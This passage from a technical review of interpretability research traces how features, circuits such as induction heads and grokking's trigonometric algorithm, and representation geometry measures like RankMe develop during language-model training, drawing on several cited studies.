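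BLOOM developed similarly, from single-language features to cross-language ones. At 6 billion tokens, many of its features were specific to one language, such as one for the main verb in English. Later features worked across several, including one that responds to words for "boss" in English, French, Spanish, Portuguese and Hindi. By 341 billion tokens, the languages written in Latin script shared many of their most important agreement features. Hindi shared fewer, and most of those responded to punctuation or brackets. Inaba and colleagues found the same order in a different model with separate autoencoders, which makes it more credible than either study could alone.

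The indirect effects are estimated from gradients, so Bayazit and colleagues compared them with the results of removing features one at a time. For the ten most important features on each task, RelIE had an average rank correlation of about 0.95 with the measured effects of removal in both Pythia and OLMo. For relative decoder norms, the correlation was 0.79 in Pythia and 0.84 in OLMo.

RelIE uses absolute values, so a feature that hurt performance early and helped equally later would score 0.5 at both checkpoints, the same as a feature whose effect never changed. Shrinkage can also distort the scores. These crosscoders used the plain penalty, and if that penalty has reduced a feature's column to zero at some checkpoint, removing the feature there has no effect. A score of 0.99 for a preposition feature at the final checkpoint could therefore mean that the model had come to rely on the feature,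 or that another entry represented the same thing earlier. The reconstructions were also less faithful later in training. Substituting them for the real activations raised the prediction loss by 0.03 at 1 billion tokens and by 0.54 at 286 billion, so the Pythia triplet misses more of what the model computes at the final checkpoint than at earlier ones.

#### How little of an activation the model needs

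Crosscoders and autoencoders are trained to reconstruct activations, which treats all parts of an activation alike, but the rest of the network may be sensitive to only a few of those parts. *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?* (Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues, 2026) measured this difference at eight checkpoints of seven small models. Four of the models (three from Pythia and one OLMo) predict the next token, and the other three fill in missing words.

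They split activations into components with four older mathematical techniques, such as singular value decomposition, instead of autoencoders. Each component $i$ then received a weight $z_i$ between 0 and 1, and an automatic procedure looked for small weights that still preserved the model's predictions:

$$\min_z \; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(H)\,\Vert\,p(\hat{H}_z)\big) + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

Here $H$ is the original activations, $\hat{H}_z$ is the activations rebuilt from the weighted components, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures the difference between the two sets of predictions. For comparison, they repeated the search to preserve the activations themselves.

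The procedure kept a median of 73% of the total possible weight to preserve the activations, but only 6.6% to preserve the predictions. With this 6.6%, the models lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on the target words, even though the rebuilt activations were very poor copies. Their squared error was 96% of the error from replacing every activation with the average one. Bernas and colleagues suggest that much of the variation in activations lies in directions that later layers barely use.

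If they are right, a large decoder norm is weak evidence that a feature matters, and a feature with a small norm may matter a good deal. However, the rebuilt activations may differ from anything the model normally produces, and the researchers tested only one predicted word per text. The study compares how well small selections work at each checkpoint. Despite its title, it does not estimate the first checkpoint at which a concept becomes sufficient or follow individual concepts through training. As training went on, the selections disturbed predictions more in the Pythia models but less in one of the word-filling models.

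### How often the data must repeat a fact

Part of the reason that some representations form early and others late lies in the training data. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied relations between pairs of things, such as a musician and an instrument or a country and its largest city. Given "Miles Davis plays the", a model has to get from its internal state for Miles Davis to one that produces "trumpet". The path runs through many nonlinear layers, but for some relations a single linear formula approximates it for nearly every pair:

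$$o \approx W s + b$$

In this formula, $s$ is the model's state for the subject in a middle layer and $o$ is the final state from which it predicts the object. The matrix $W$ describes how small changes in $s$ affect $o$, averaged over eight example pairs. To test the formula, the researchers used it to edit the subject's state so that the model would give another pair's answer, such as "guitar" for Miles Davis. The success rate of these edits is the relation's causality score, and the researchers treated relations scoring above 0.9 as nearly perfectly linear.

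They then counted how often the two members of each pair occurred in the same training sequence. For two OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, they could count these at each of eight checkpoints because Ai2 publishes what is needed to reconstruct the training batches. For GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, they had counts only for the full dataset. Causality scores averaged above 0.9 once the pairs in a relation had occurred together an average of about 1,000 times for the larger OLMo model, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for the smaller OLMo model.

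The stage of training made little difference in the OLMo models. A relation that had passed the threshold was very likely to have a linear form even at the first checkpoint, after 41 billion tokens. This would help explain why representations form at such different times. If the pairs in a relation occur together 25 times per billion tokens, the larger OLMo model reaches 1,000 occurrences after 40 billion tokens, but if they occur together once per billion, it needs a trillion. But the linear formula describes a whole relation, and Merullo and colleagues did not test whether single features of the kind crosscoders find have similar thresholds.

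Causality scores correlated strongly with how often the subject and object occurred together (0.82), and less with the frequency of the subject alone (0.66) or the object alone (0.59). This correlation doesn't establish that frequency causes the linear form, because frequent relations may also be easier in other ways, and the study did not retrain models on altered data to test this. A model can also answer well without the linear form. For stars and their constellations, which occurred together only about 21 times on average, the larger OLMo model was right 84% of the time when given examples first, but the causality score was 44%.

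Merullo and colleagues also used a model's linear representations to estimate word frequencies in its training data, a method meant for data that developers have not published. They fitted a statistical model to OLMo's linear representations and applied it to GPT-J. Its estimates of how often an object occurred in GPT-J's data were within a factor of ten in 65% of cases, against 42% for a version based on the language model's probabilities and accuracy. From GPT-J to OLMo, the figures were 49% and 41%. Some individual errors were very large. From the star Arcturus, the method estimated 974,550 mentions of the constellation Boötes, when the true figure was 2,817.

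## How circuits form during training

Crosscoders track individual features, but a circuit consists of several components and may do nothing useful until all of them are in place. Slow changes inside a network could therefore produce a sudden change in its output. Researchers have studied this most closely in induction heads.

### Two heads that continue a pattern

Take the tokens "red fish blue red". The last time "red" occurred, "fish" followed it, so a model that continues the pattern should predict "fish". Two attention heads in different layers can do this together. The earlier head attends from each token to the one before it and leaves a mark in the residual stream:

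| Position | Token | Mark from the earlier head |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | red | none |
| 2 | fish | preceded by "red" |
| 3 | blue | preceded by "fish" |
| 4 | red | preceded by "blue" |

The later head is the induction head. At position 4, it compares the current token, "red", with the marks, and the mark at position 2 matches. It attends to that position and copies the token there, which raises the score for "fish". The procedure doesn't depend on the particular words, so it also works for pairs that never occurred in the training data.

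An ordinary one-layer model cannot do this. A head's attention to a position depends only on the current token and the vector at that position, and the vector for "fish" contains no information about "red" until an earlier layer adds it.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, defined induction heads by what they do, which made it possible to look for them in large models. To test for them, they repeated a string of 25 random tokens four times. A head's prefix-matching score is the average share of its attention that goes to the tokens that followed the current token in earlier repeats. In "p q r p q r", for example, the correct target for the second "p" is the first "q". If a head gives its correct targets 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 of its attention at the three repeated tokens, it scores 0.8. Because the tokens are random, a head cannot score well by relying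 on words that usually go together. An induction head must also raise the output score of the token it attends to. In Anthropic's larger models, a few heads attended to the correct token but lowered its output score, so they were not counted as induction heads.

### Anthropic's 2022 report

Olsson and colleagues wrote the first major company report on how internal structure forms during training. They studied 34 transformers. The small ones had one to six layers, and they saved 200 snapshots of each over about 10 billion tokens. For six larger models, with 13 million to 13 billion parameters, they had only 14 or 15 snapshots each, with the training step doubling between snapshots.

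The researchers wanted to explain in-context learning, which they defined as a model predicting later tokens in a text better than earlier ones. They measured it as the loss at the 50th token minus the loss at the 500th. In models with more than one layer, this difference rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, and then stayed there. At a difference of 0.4, the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. Induction heads formed during the same period of training.

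The change was large enough to leave a bump in the overall loss curve, a stretch where the loss fell faster than just before or after. Most new skills affect too few tokens to be visible there. In the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, predictions changed during the window in ways that induction heads would produce. The end of the repeated phrase "The Dursleys" became much easier to predict, while the first mention of "Mrs Potter" became harder because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

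A coincidence in timing is still only a correlation, so the researchers altered the architecture. An attention head compares a query vector from the current position with a key vector $k_j$ from each position $j$. In the altered "smeared key" models, each key could include part of the previous token's key:

$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + \big(1-\sigma(\alpha)\big)\,k_{j-1}$$

Here $\sigma(\alpha)$ is a number between 0 and 1 that each head learns. The blend supplies the mark that normally requires an earlier head. With this change, one-layer models developed in-context learning, which they otherwise never did to any great extent, and two-layer models developed it earlier than usual. This is much better evidence than matching curves, because making the mechanism easier to build changed whether and when the ability appeared. It shows that induction is enough to produce the jump, but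 a large model could also have other mechanisms.

They also removed attention heads one at a time, in more than 50,000 ablations. In small models without MLP layers, nearly all in-context learning came from induction heads. They did not run these ablations on the larger models because of the cost. Their own grading of the evidence reflects this:

| Claim | Small models, attention only | Small models with MLP layers | Large models |
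|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The mechanistic evidence for large models consisted of a few examples. One head in the 13-billion-parameter model passed the random-token tests and also attended to the matching word in another language when the text was a translation.

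Olsson and colleagues listed several reasons for caution. With 15 snapshots, two changes can easily seem to coincide. Both changes might also have a common cause. A model may first learn to use one layer's output in another, which would make induction heads and much else possible. And the mechanism behind the score could change after the jump even if the score stays constant. They thought the case for induction heads was stronger at the moment of the jump than at the end of training.

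### What open models confirmed and revised

The definition requires only a model's attention patterns and outputs, so outsiders could test it without Anthropic's snapshots, and two did so in comments published with the paper. Tom Lieberum, then a master's student, found likely induction heads in the public GPT-2 and GPT-Neo models. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, reported that the heads appeared reliably in two-layer models. His group found that replacing an induction head's attention with a simple version of the rule recovered about 65% of the loss that removing the head had caused, so the textbook account describes most but not all of what such a head does. Letting the rule match two preceding tokens recovered another 10%.

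Two studies have since added detail on how the circuit forms, using small transformers that were not trained on ordinary text. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), the loss on a controlled task fell suddenly to almost zero as induction heads appeared in the second layer. Cutting the first layer's direct connection to the output after that drop lowered accuracy by 0.01 percentage points, although first-layer heads had helped predictions directly at earlier checkpoints. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) proved for a minimal task and a modified transformer that training stays within a 19-dimensional part of the space of possible weights. In their experiments, three of those dimensions accounted for the induction head, and the time the head took to appear grew with the square of the context length.

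The bigger revision is to the role of induction heads in in-context learning. Most researchers use "in-context learning" to mean continuing a task from several examples in the prompt, such as "hot: cold, tall: short, big:", which is narrower than what Olsson and colleagues measured. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) traced this ability to heads whose outputs encode the task. In GPT-J, some of the most influential of these heads were also induction heads. Others attended to the example answers in the same way but did not show the induction pattern on repeated random tokens.

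Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two mechanisms in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To find function-vector (FV) heads, they averaged a head's output over many good prompts for a task. They then took prompts with the example answers shuffled, inserted that average, and measured how much it helped the correct answer $y$:

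$$S_{FV} = p(y \mid \text{shuffled prompt, average inserted}) - p(y \mid \text{shuffled prompt})$$

If the model gives "small" a probability of 0.1 after a shuffled prompt about opposites and 0.3 with the average in place, the head scores 0.2 on that prompt.

Yin and Steinhardt compared the top 2% of attention heads by induction score with the top 2% by function vector (FV) score. The two groups did not overlap in seven models and overlapped by 5–15% in the rest. But a typical FV head ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and vice versa. Removing the top induction heads therefore also removes some heads with high FV scores. Earlier ablation studies had not controlled for this, so Yin and Steinhardt kept the top FV heads when removing induction heads, and the top induction heads when removing FV heads.

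With that control, removing induction heads from models with more than a billion parameters hurt accuracy on example-based tasks about as little as removing random heads. Removing FV heads hurt it badly. Induction heads mattered more on the older measure, the difference in loss between positions 50 and 500, in all but the smaller models. So the 2022 finding holds up for what Anthropic's researchers measured, but it does not explain how larger models learn a task from examples. In the smallest model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally, so a study confined to small models would have missed the difference.

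Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads appeared around step 1,000 in seven Pythia models and FV heads around step 16,000, though the timing is approximate because they examined only eight checkpoints per model. Induction scores rose sharply and levelled off, while FV scores climbed slowly until the end of training. Many of the eventual FV heads had high induction scores at first, which faded as their FV scores grew. No head changed from FV to induction. They suggest that induction is a stepping stone to the more complex FV mechanism. Alternatively, these heads may come to do several jobs at once, which would dilute their induction scores. FV heads with low induction scores still matter a great deal, which counts against this explanation. But the stepping-stone account does not explain why some FV heads never had high induction scores. The study did not include the obvious test, which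 is to suppress induction heads during training and see whether FV heads still form.

### Grokking, where the growth is hidden

In grokking, a network fits its training examples perfectly but fails on new ones for a long time, then abruptly succeeds on them. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what happens inside one such network, a one-layer transformer that learned addition modulo 113. Totals wrap round after 112, so 100 + 50 gives 37. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got all the training pairs right, but test accuracy stayed low until about the 10,000th pass through the training data.

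The finished network treats numbers as angles. For a few whole numbers $k$, it turns each input $n$ into the sine and cosine of the angle $w_k n$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. It then uses school trigonometry to add $\theta$ and $\phi$, the angles of the two inputs $a$ and $b$:

$$\cos(\theta+\phi) = \cos\theta\,\cos\phi - \sin\theta\,\sin\phi$$

A matching identity gives the sine. From these values, the last step computes a score for every candidate answer $c$:

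$$\text{score}(c) \approx \sum_k \alpha_k \cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big)$$

The cosine is largest when $c$ equals $a+b$ modulo 113. Reducing the sum modulo 113 takes no separate step, because adding 113 to a number rotates its angle by a whole number of full turns.

A single frequency would barely separate the correct answer from some wrong ones. With $k=14$ alone, the correct answer scores 1 and an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, since $14 \times 8 = 112$ is almost a full circle. The network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If they are weighted equally, the correct answer scores 5 and the same wrong answer scores about 1.4.

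Nanda and colleagues checked this account by removing frequencies from the network's output. Removing any one of the five raised the loss significantly. Removing everything except those five cut the loss by 70%.

#### Two measures and three phases

Because the researchers knew the finished algorithm, they could look for it at earlier checkpoints, using two measures. Restricted loss is the loss when the output keeps only the five key frequencies, and it falls as the trigonometric circuit becomes able to do the task alone. Excluded loss is the loss on training pairs when the output lacks those five frequencies. Memorised answers stay fairly accurate without them, so excluded loss is low while the network relies on memory and rises as it comes to rely on the circuit.

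| Phase | Passes through the data | Ordinary losses | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Training loss falls, test loss stays high | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Both flat | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Test loss drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

For 8,000 passes, the network was building a general solution, but the ordinary losses showed no sign of it. Weight decay, a standard setting that shrinks all weights slightly at each step, drove this process. Once the network gets the training answers right, the remaining pressure is towards smaller weights, which favours the trigonometric circuit because it needs smaller weights than a memorised table. In these experiments, networks without weight decay or a similar pressure never grokked. With enough training data, the delay between the drop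 in training loss and the drop in test loss disappeared.

The circuit did not show in the test results earlier because the memorised solution was still active. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes memorisation as adding noise that swamps the general algorithm on unfamiliar pairs. Suppose the circuit gives the correct answer a lead of $g$ points, and the noise raises some wrong answer by 3 to 5 points, depending on the pair. Every test answer is wrong while $g$ grows from 0 to 3, and accuracy then climbs from zero to 100% as $g$ grows from 3 to 5. The climb is steeper if weight decay is shrinking the noise at the same time. In the real network, the test loss, which has no built-in threshold, also dropped suddenly, so the abruptness was not just an artefact of scoring answers as right or wrong.

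Later work supports the idea of two competing solutions. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Varma and co-authors explained grokking by how efficiently each solution uses its weights, and correctly predicted "ungrokking", in which a network that has generalised goes back to memorising. It is less clear why training arrives at a particular algorithm. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) points out that transformers can solve modular addition with either of two algorithms, called Clock and Pizza. A measure designed for one could mislead when applied to a network that is learning the other.

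#### How far this carries over to language models

The three phases probably do not occur in ordinary pretraining, because they depend on a small set of examples that the network sees thousands of times and can memorise completely. The models that Olsson and colleagues studied, by contrast, never saw the same training data twice.

The more general lesson is that a circuit can grow for a long time before it affects test results. To detect this growth, Nanda and colleagues first had to work out the finished circuit by hand, in a network that performs only one task. They could use their measures to describe a jump in test results afterward, but not to predict when it would come. They called for measures that do not depend on the task, and one candidate is the local learning coefficient, which estimates how many effective parameters a network uses.

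### Stable algorithms with changing parts

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, tracked circuits during the training of small but real language models. They located circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and tested behaviour in models with up to 12 billion. The tasks were making a verb agree with its subject, choosing the right name in the sentence about Mary and John, choosing a pronoun that fits a person's name, and completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year.

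For each task and checkpoint, the researchers estimated how much each connection between components mattered, then looked for the smallest set of connections that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance. To test a set, they replaced the signals on all the other connections with signals from an altered sentence, such as one in which Mary and John swap roles. If the model still gave the original answer, the chosen connections accounted for most of its performance on the task.

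The relevant heads appeared at similar points in models of different sizes:

| Type of head | What it does | When it appeared in most models |
|---|---|---|
| Induction | Continues a repeated pattern | Soon after 2 billion tokens |
| Successor | Promotes the next item in a series, such as Friday after Thursday | At about the same time |
| Name-mover | Copies the correct name to the output | Between 2 and 8 billion tokens |
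| Copy-suppression | Lowers the score of repeated words that are already likely | Over the same period, at varying speeds |

The first row agrees with Anthropic's result, in models that anyone can download. Each type of head formed just before the corresponding ability improved or as it did. Beyond a certain size, larger models did not learn the tasks any faster, and on the task with names the two largest learned about as fast as the 160-million-parameter model. Tigges and colleagues suggest that models learn abilities in order of how often the training data require them. The Pythia models were all trained on the same data, which fits that idea but also means that the agreement between sizes may not extend to models trained on other data.

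Individual heads gained and lost roles during training, though performance barely changed. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head in the fourth layer became a name-mover after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion. The main successor head faded towards the end of training, just as a head in another layer took over.

The researchers worked out the trained model's circuit for the task with names to see whether the algorithm changed as well. Some heads detect that John has already occurred twice. A second group passes this on and steers the name-mover heads away from John, so they copy Mary. The researchers then measured how much of the performance depended on each link at earlier checkpoints. The links generally accounted for over half of the effect they could have had, and the final step for over 70%, with no sharp shifts when heads swapped roles. The same description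 fitted models up to 2.8 billion parameters, with small differences.

This is good evidence that an algorithm can outlast the heads that carry it out, but it covers only one algorithm. The researchers based their description of the algorithm on the end of training and tested it only on checkpoints that already had every type of head. If the model had first solved the task in some other way, this test would not have revealed it. The researchers expect that results may differ on harder tasks, which have more possible solutions.

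#### A circuit that goes on shrinking

In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) examined one task, again subject-verb agreement, at the level of neurons. They used sentences with subjects like "The keys to the cabinet". They studied the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model and ten runs of the 410-million-parameter one, each from a different seed.

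The behaviour developed quickly. At step 512, every model chose singular verbs whatever the subject and got fewer than 2% of the sentence pairs right. The ten smaller models had a median accuracy of 96.9% by step 2,000 and 91.7% at the end of training.

To find out which neurons were responsible, the researchers used two causal tests. Let $G$ be the model's preference for "is" over "are", as a difference in log probability, after a singular subject, and let $G'$ be the same quantity after the plural version:

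$$\text{necessity} = \frac{G - G_{\text{avg}}}{G}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{G - G_{\text{swap}}}{G - G'}$$

$G_{\text{avg}}$ is the preference after replacing the chosen neurons' activations with their averages, and $G_{\text{swap}}$ is the preference after replacing them with their values from the plural sentence. If $G$ is 3 and $G'$ is −3, a swap that brings the preference to zero has a sufficiency of 0.5. The researchers counted how many neurons at the subject's position they had to replace to reach 0.5 on both tests.

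In most runs, the number of neurons in the circuit fell for about half of training, long after accuracy had levelled off. In the 1-billion-parameter model, it was 42 at step 8,000 and 21 at step 18,000. All 21 were among the earlier 42, so the circuit had mostly lost neurons instead of gaining new ones. The count had risen back to 41 by step 50,000, and in two models it rose substantially.

The route from subject to verb also changed. In the 1-billion-parameter model, two attention heads carried the information early in training and a third carried it later. Many of the same neurons stayed involved but fed a different head. By the end of training, 18 neurons and one head made up the main pathway, and this small circuit also worked on other sentence types and on real sentences from Wikipedia.

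Yao and colleagues compare this with grokking, where a compact general solution also replaces an earlier one after training accuracy has peaked. The likeness is partial because their models already handled unseen test sentences at step 2,000, so they did not need the later reorganisation to generalise. Because of that reorganisation, someone who examined the circuit right after the model had learned the task would have named the wrong heads for the finished model.

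### Circuits in post-training

Far less is known about circuits after pretraining. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, mapped them every 100 steps while training small Qwen models on mathematics problems. They called an attention head emergent if it belonged to the trained model's circuit but not to the base model's.

Supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions added many such heads. About half appeared within the first 100 steps, and most lasted. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same question and favours the better ones, added few heads to the circuit. Many of them soon dropped out, and their number rose and fell with the reward. Park and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning builds new pathways while GRPO mostly adjusts existing ones. When they repeated the fine-tuning on a Llama model, heads again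 accumulated, though in earlier layers.

Their ablations give this conclusion uneven support. They removed small groups of heads from two models that had learned to reason from a stronger model's answers, and scored the results on two mathematics competitions (percentage of problems solved):

| Heads removed | 1.5 billion: AIME 2024 | 1.5 billion: AMC | 7 billion: AIME 2024 | 7 billion: AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
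| None | 30.0 | 66.2 | 40.0 | 81.9 |
| Emergent reasoning heads | 26.6 | 59.0 | 53.3 | 78.3 |
| Heads only in the base model's circuit | 30.0 | 53.0 | 53.3 | 83.1 |
| Heads from a trivia circuit | 0.0 | 0.0 | 50.0 | 79.5 |

AIME has 30 problems a year, so the fall from 30.0 to 26.6 is a single problem. On AMC, the smaller model's score fell more when the old heads were removed than when the new ones were. The larger model's AIME score rose when its supposed reasoning heads were removed, and rose by the same amount when heads from the base circuit were removed. In a separate test, removing about ten of the heads that fine-tuning had added brought scores close to zero. But removing trivia heads did the same to the smaller distilled model, so a drop this large may show only that the removal damaged the model as a whole.

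The method used to find the heads may also exaggerate the differences. The researchers identified each circuit by contrasting typical openings from the two kinds of model, such as "To determine the" and "Okay, so I have this problem". They treated the base model's style as the normal case for one circuit and the altered case for the other. Some emergent heads may therefore reflect how an answer starts and have little to do with how the model solves the problem. Since a circuit includes only the top-ranked connections, a head near the cutoff can also enter or leave it even if its importance has hardly changed. This could explain some of the turnover under GRPO.

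## Measuring the whole network: representation geometry and the loss landscape

Researchers have to identify a circuit before they can follow it through training, and most of the structure in a language model is still unidentified. Some researchers therefore track numbers that describe the whole network and can be computed without knowing its features or circuits. These numbers measure how the model's activations spread out in space, how far its weights could move without making its predictions worse, or how a small change at one layer affects the layers after it.

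### How many directions the activations use

Suppose a researcher runs 15,000 texts through a model and keeps the final-layer activation at the last token of each. If the residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, the result is 15,000 points in a 4,096-dimensional space. The points may spread in every direction, or they may lie close to a line. Singular value decomposition finds the perpendicular directions along which they spread and gives each one a singular value $\sigma_i$, which measures the amount of spread. The effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of the normalised singular values:

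$$p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}, \qquad \text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

Researchers call this measure RankMe when they apply it to activations. If four singular values are equal, each has a share of 0.25 and RankMe is 4. With shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, RankMe is about 1.2, although the points still vary in all four directions.

Some papers square the singular values first, which turns them into variances. If the shares of variance are 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the squared version gives 1.2 and the unsquared version gives 2.2. RankMe values from two papers are therefore comparable only if both used the same version.

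A related measure, the eigenvalue decay exponent $\alpha$, describes how quickly the variances $\lambda_i$ shrink when sorted from largest to smallest:

$$\lambda_i \propto i^{-\alpha}$$

At $\alpha = 1$ the tenth direction has a tenth of the variance of the first, and at $\alpha = 2$ it has a hundredth. A larger exponent therefore means that the variance of the activations is concentrated in fewer directions. Unlike RankMe, the exponent does not grow with model width.

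RankMe and $\alpha$ do not depend on what the directions represent. If training replaced a direction for French text with one for legal text that had the same variance, both numbers would stay the same.

### Expansion and contraction in pretraining

Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, computed both measures, using variances, for checkpoints of OLMo 2 and Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. The loss fell almost steadily during training, but RankMe fell, rose and fell again. They divide pretraining into three phases:

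| Phase | RankMe | What else happens |
|---|---|---|
| Warmup | Falls rapidly | The learning rate, which scales each training step, climbs to its peak |
| Entropy-seeking | Rises two- to threefold | Predictions come to match the statistics of short word sequences |
| Compression-seeking | Falls | Accuracy on factual questions rises |

The same sequence of phases appeared in intermediate layers and with other sets of texts. The representations of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model expanded and contracted again later in training, so long runs may have more than three phases.

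Two later papers found a similar pattern in Pythia. In *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026), the initial collapse was deepest around step 32, long before step 1,000, when crosscoders show most features starting to form. The late contraction was mild in the 2.8-billion-parameter model, where RankMe on ordinary text fell from 520 to 484 between step 100,000 and the end of training. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) reports the same fall, recovery and late decline in the 1.4-billion-parameter model, using a different measure of dimension. Because both papers studied the Pythia family again, they mainly confirm that the measurement is sound, and the OLMo 2 results are better evidence that the pattern is general.

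#### Links to memorisation and skill

Li and colleagues measured memorisation by comparing each Pythia model with a lookup table. The table finds the longest stretch at the end of a text that also occurs in the training data, and predicts what followed it there. On questions from the TriviaQA test, about 72% of the matches were at most four tokens long. Agreement between model and table rose during the expansion, peaked near its end, and then levelled off or declined slightly.

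Accuracy on SciQ, a multiple-choice science test, improved during both the expansion and the contraction. Accuracy on TriviaQA, where the model has to produce the answer, rose mostly during the contraction. Li and colleagues suggest that models learn short-range statistics first and long-range dependencies later. But the two tests also differ in format, and a model may be able to pick an answer from a list long before it can produce that answer.

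They also report a negative correlation between RankMe and SciQ accuracy, of −0.64 to −0.89 in the larger Pythia models. The correlation is not very informative by itself, because SciQ accuracy rose both while RankMe was rising and while it was falling, so the result depends on how many checkpoints come from each phase.

When Li and colleagues kept only the ten directions with the most variance, the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model's SciQ accuracy fell from 84% to 23%, about the level of guessing among four options. When they removed only those ten directions, accuracy was 85%. This fits Bernas and colleagues' finding that much of the variation in activations has little effect on predictions. Li and colleagues conclude that a measure should include all the directions, as RankMe does. But RankMe weights directions by variance, so growth in a few directions the model barely needs can lower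 it sharply.

#### A possible cause

Li and colleagues reproduced the three phases in a model simple enough to analyse mathematically, with one linear layer that produces features and another that assigns scores to classes. The phases appeared only when some classes were much more common than others and there were fewer feature dimensions than classes. Language models meet both conditions, since some tokens are far more frequent than others and a vocabulary has many more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions.

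In the simple model, common classes separate first, and the feature space expands as predictions for them become more confident. Rare classes separate later, when the dimensions are already in use. Gradient descent strengthens each direction in proportion to its existing size, so most of the new information goes into the dominant directions, which lowers the effective rank. When the researchers removed either the uneven class frequencies or the limit on dimensions, the features only expanded. The phases could therefore arise from uneven word frequencies and limited dimensions, without any change in the kind of computation the model performs.

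### Opposite effects in post-training

Li and colleagues also tracked RankMe through the post-training of Tülu 3.1, which Ai2 made from Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. RankMe rose during both supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation, then fell during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the stage in which a program checks the model's answers.

The fall coincided with less varied answers to mathematics problems. After 2,400 steps of RLVR, the model solved more problems than the starting model when each had 16 attempts per problem, but fewer when each had 256. RLVR seems to have made the model more reliable at approaches it already used and less likely to try rarer ones.

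For supervised fine-tuning, Li and colleagues took checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model from different points in pretraining and fine-tuned each on the same set of dialogues. Longer pretraining gave a lower loss on new dialogues from that set but a higher loss on dialogues from another source. They connect this to a higher RankMe in the longer-trained models. Because the experiment varied the amount of pretraining, RankMe may only have changed alongside whatever caused the difference.

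The contrast between training methods comes from one recipe, in which RLVR always came last. The researchers could not repeat any of the original training runs with new seeds, and they describe their findings as primarily correlational.

### Training settings also change the geometry

In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) give the strongest reason not to treat effective rank as a measure of quality. They trained 108 small OLMo-style models, with 4 to 75 million non-embedding parameters, and systematically varied the settings. They mainly measured the effective rank of the unembedding matrix, which turns the final activation into token scores, and computed it from unsquared singular values.

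Better models tended to have a higher effective rank, with many exceptions. Larger batches and stronger weight decay each raised it without reliably improving predictions. The geometry of final-layer activations varied less between models and did not predict performance reliably either.

Small Pythia models get worse towards the end of training just as the effective rank of their unembedding matrix drops, and other researchers had blamed the drop. Kulkarni and colleagues also tested this claim by training a model that matched the 14-million-parameter Pythia model except for the arrangement of its attention layers. Its effective rank did not collapse, and it did not get worse. When they trained the same design with less data and smaller batches, it lost much of its effective rank but its loss still did not get worse, so low effective rank was not enough to cause the damage.

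These comparisons are between finished models, whereas Li and colleagues followed individual runs, so the two studies are compatible. Kulkarni and colleagues' results suggest that the learning-rate schedule may also influence the late contraction. Their models kept a higher effective rank when the learning rate ended at 10% of its peak than when it fell to 1% or zero. The learning rate also declines after warmup in OLMo 2 and Pythia. Retraining one of these models with a constant learning rate would show how much of the contraction is due to the schedule.

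### The local learning coefficient

Another set of methods examines the weights instead of the activations. In the loss landscape, each location is a possible setting of the weights, and its height is the loss. Training moves the model downhill. At a low point, some changes to the weights raise the loss, while others leave it unchanged because another weight can compensate. In singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, this freedom is central to a model's complexity.

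Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, define the local learning coefficient (LLC), written $\lambda$, through the volume $V(\epsilon)$ of nearby weight settings whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the minimum. As $\epsilon$ approaches zero,

$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\,\big(\log(1/\epsilon)\big)^{m-1}$$

where $c$ is a constant and $m$ is a whole number called the multiplicity. When $m = 1$, each halving of $\epsilon$ divides the volume by $2^{\lambda}$. Three examples with two weights, $u$ and $v$, show what $\lambda$ counts:

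| Loss near the minimum | Region with loss below $\epsilon$ | LLC |
|---|---|---|
| $u^2 + v^2$ | A disc with area proportional to $\epsilon$ | 1 |
| $(u+v)^2$ | A strip with width proportional to $\epsilon^{1/2}$ | 1/2 |
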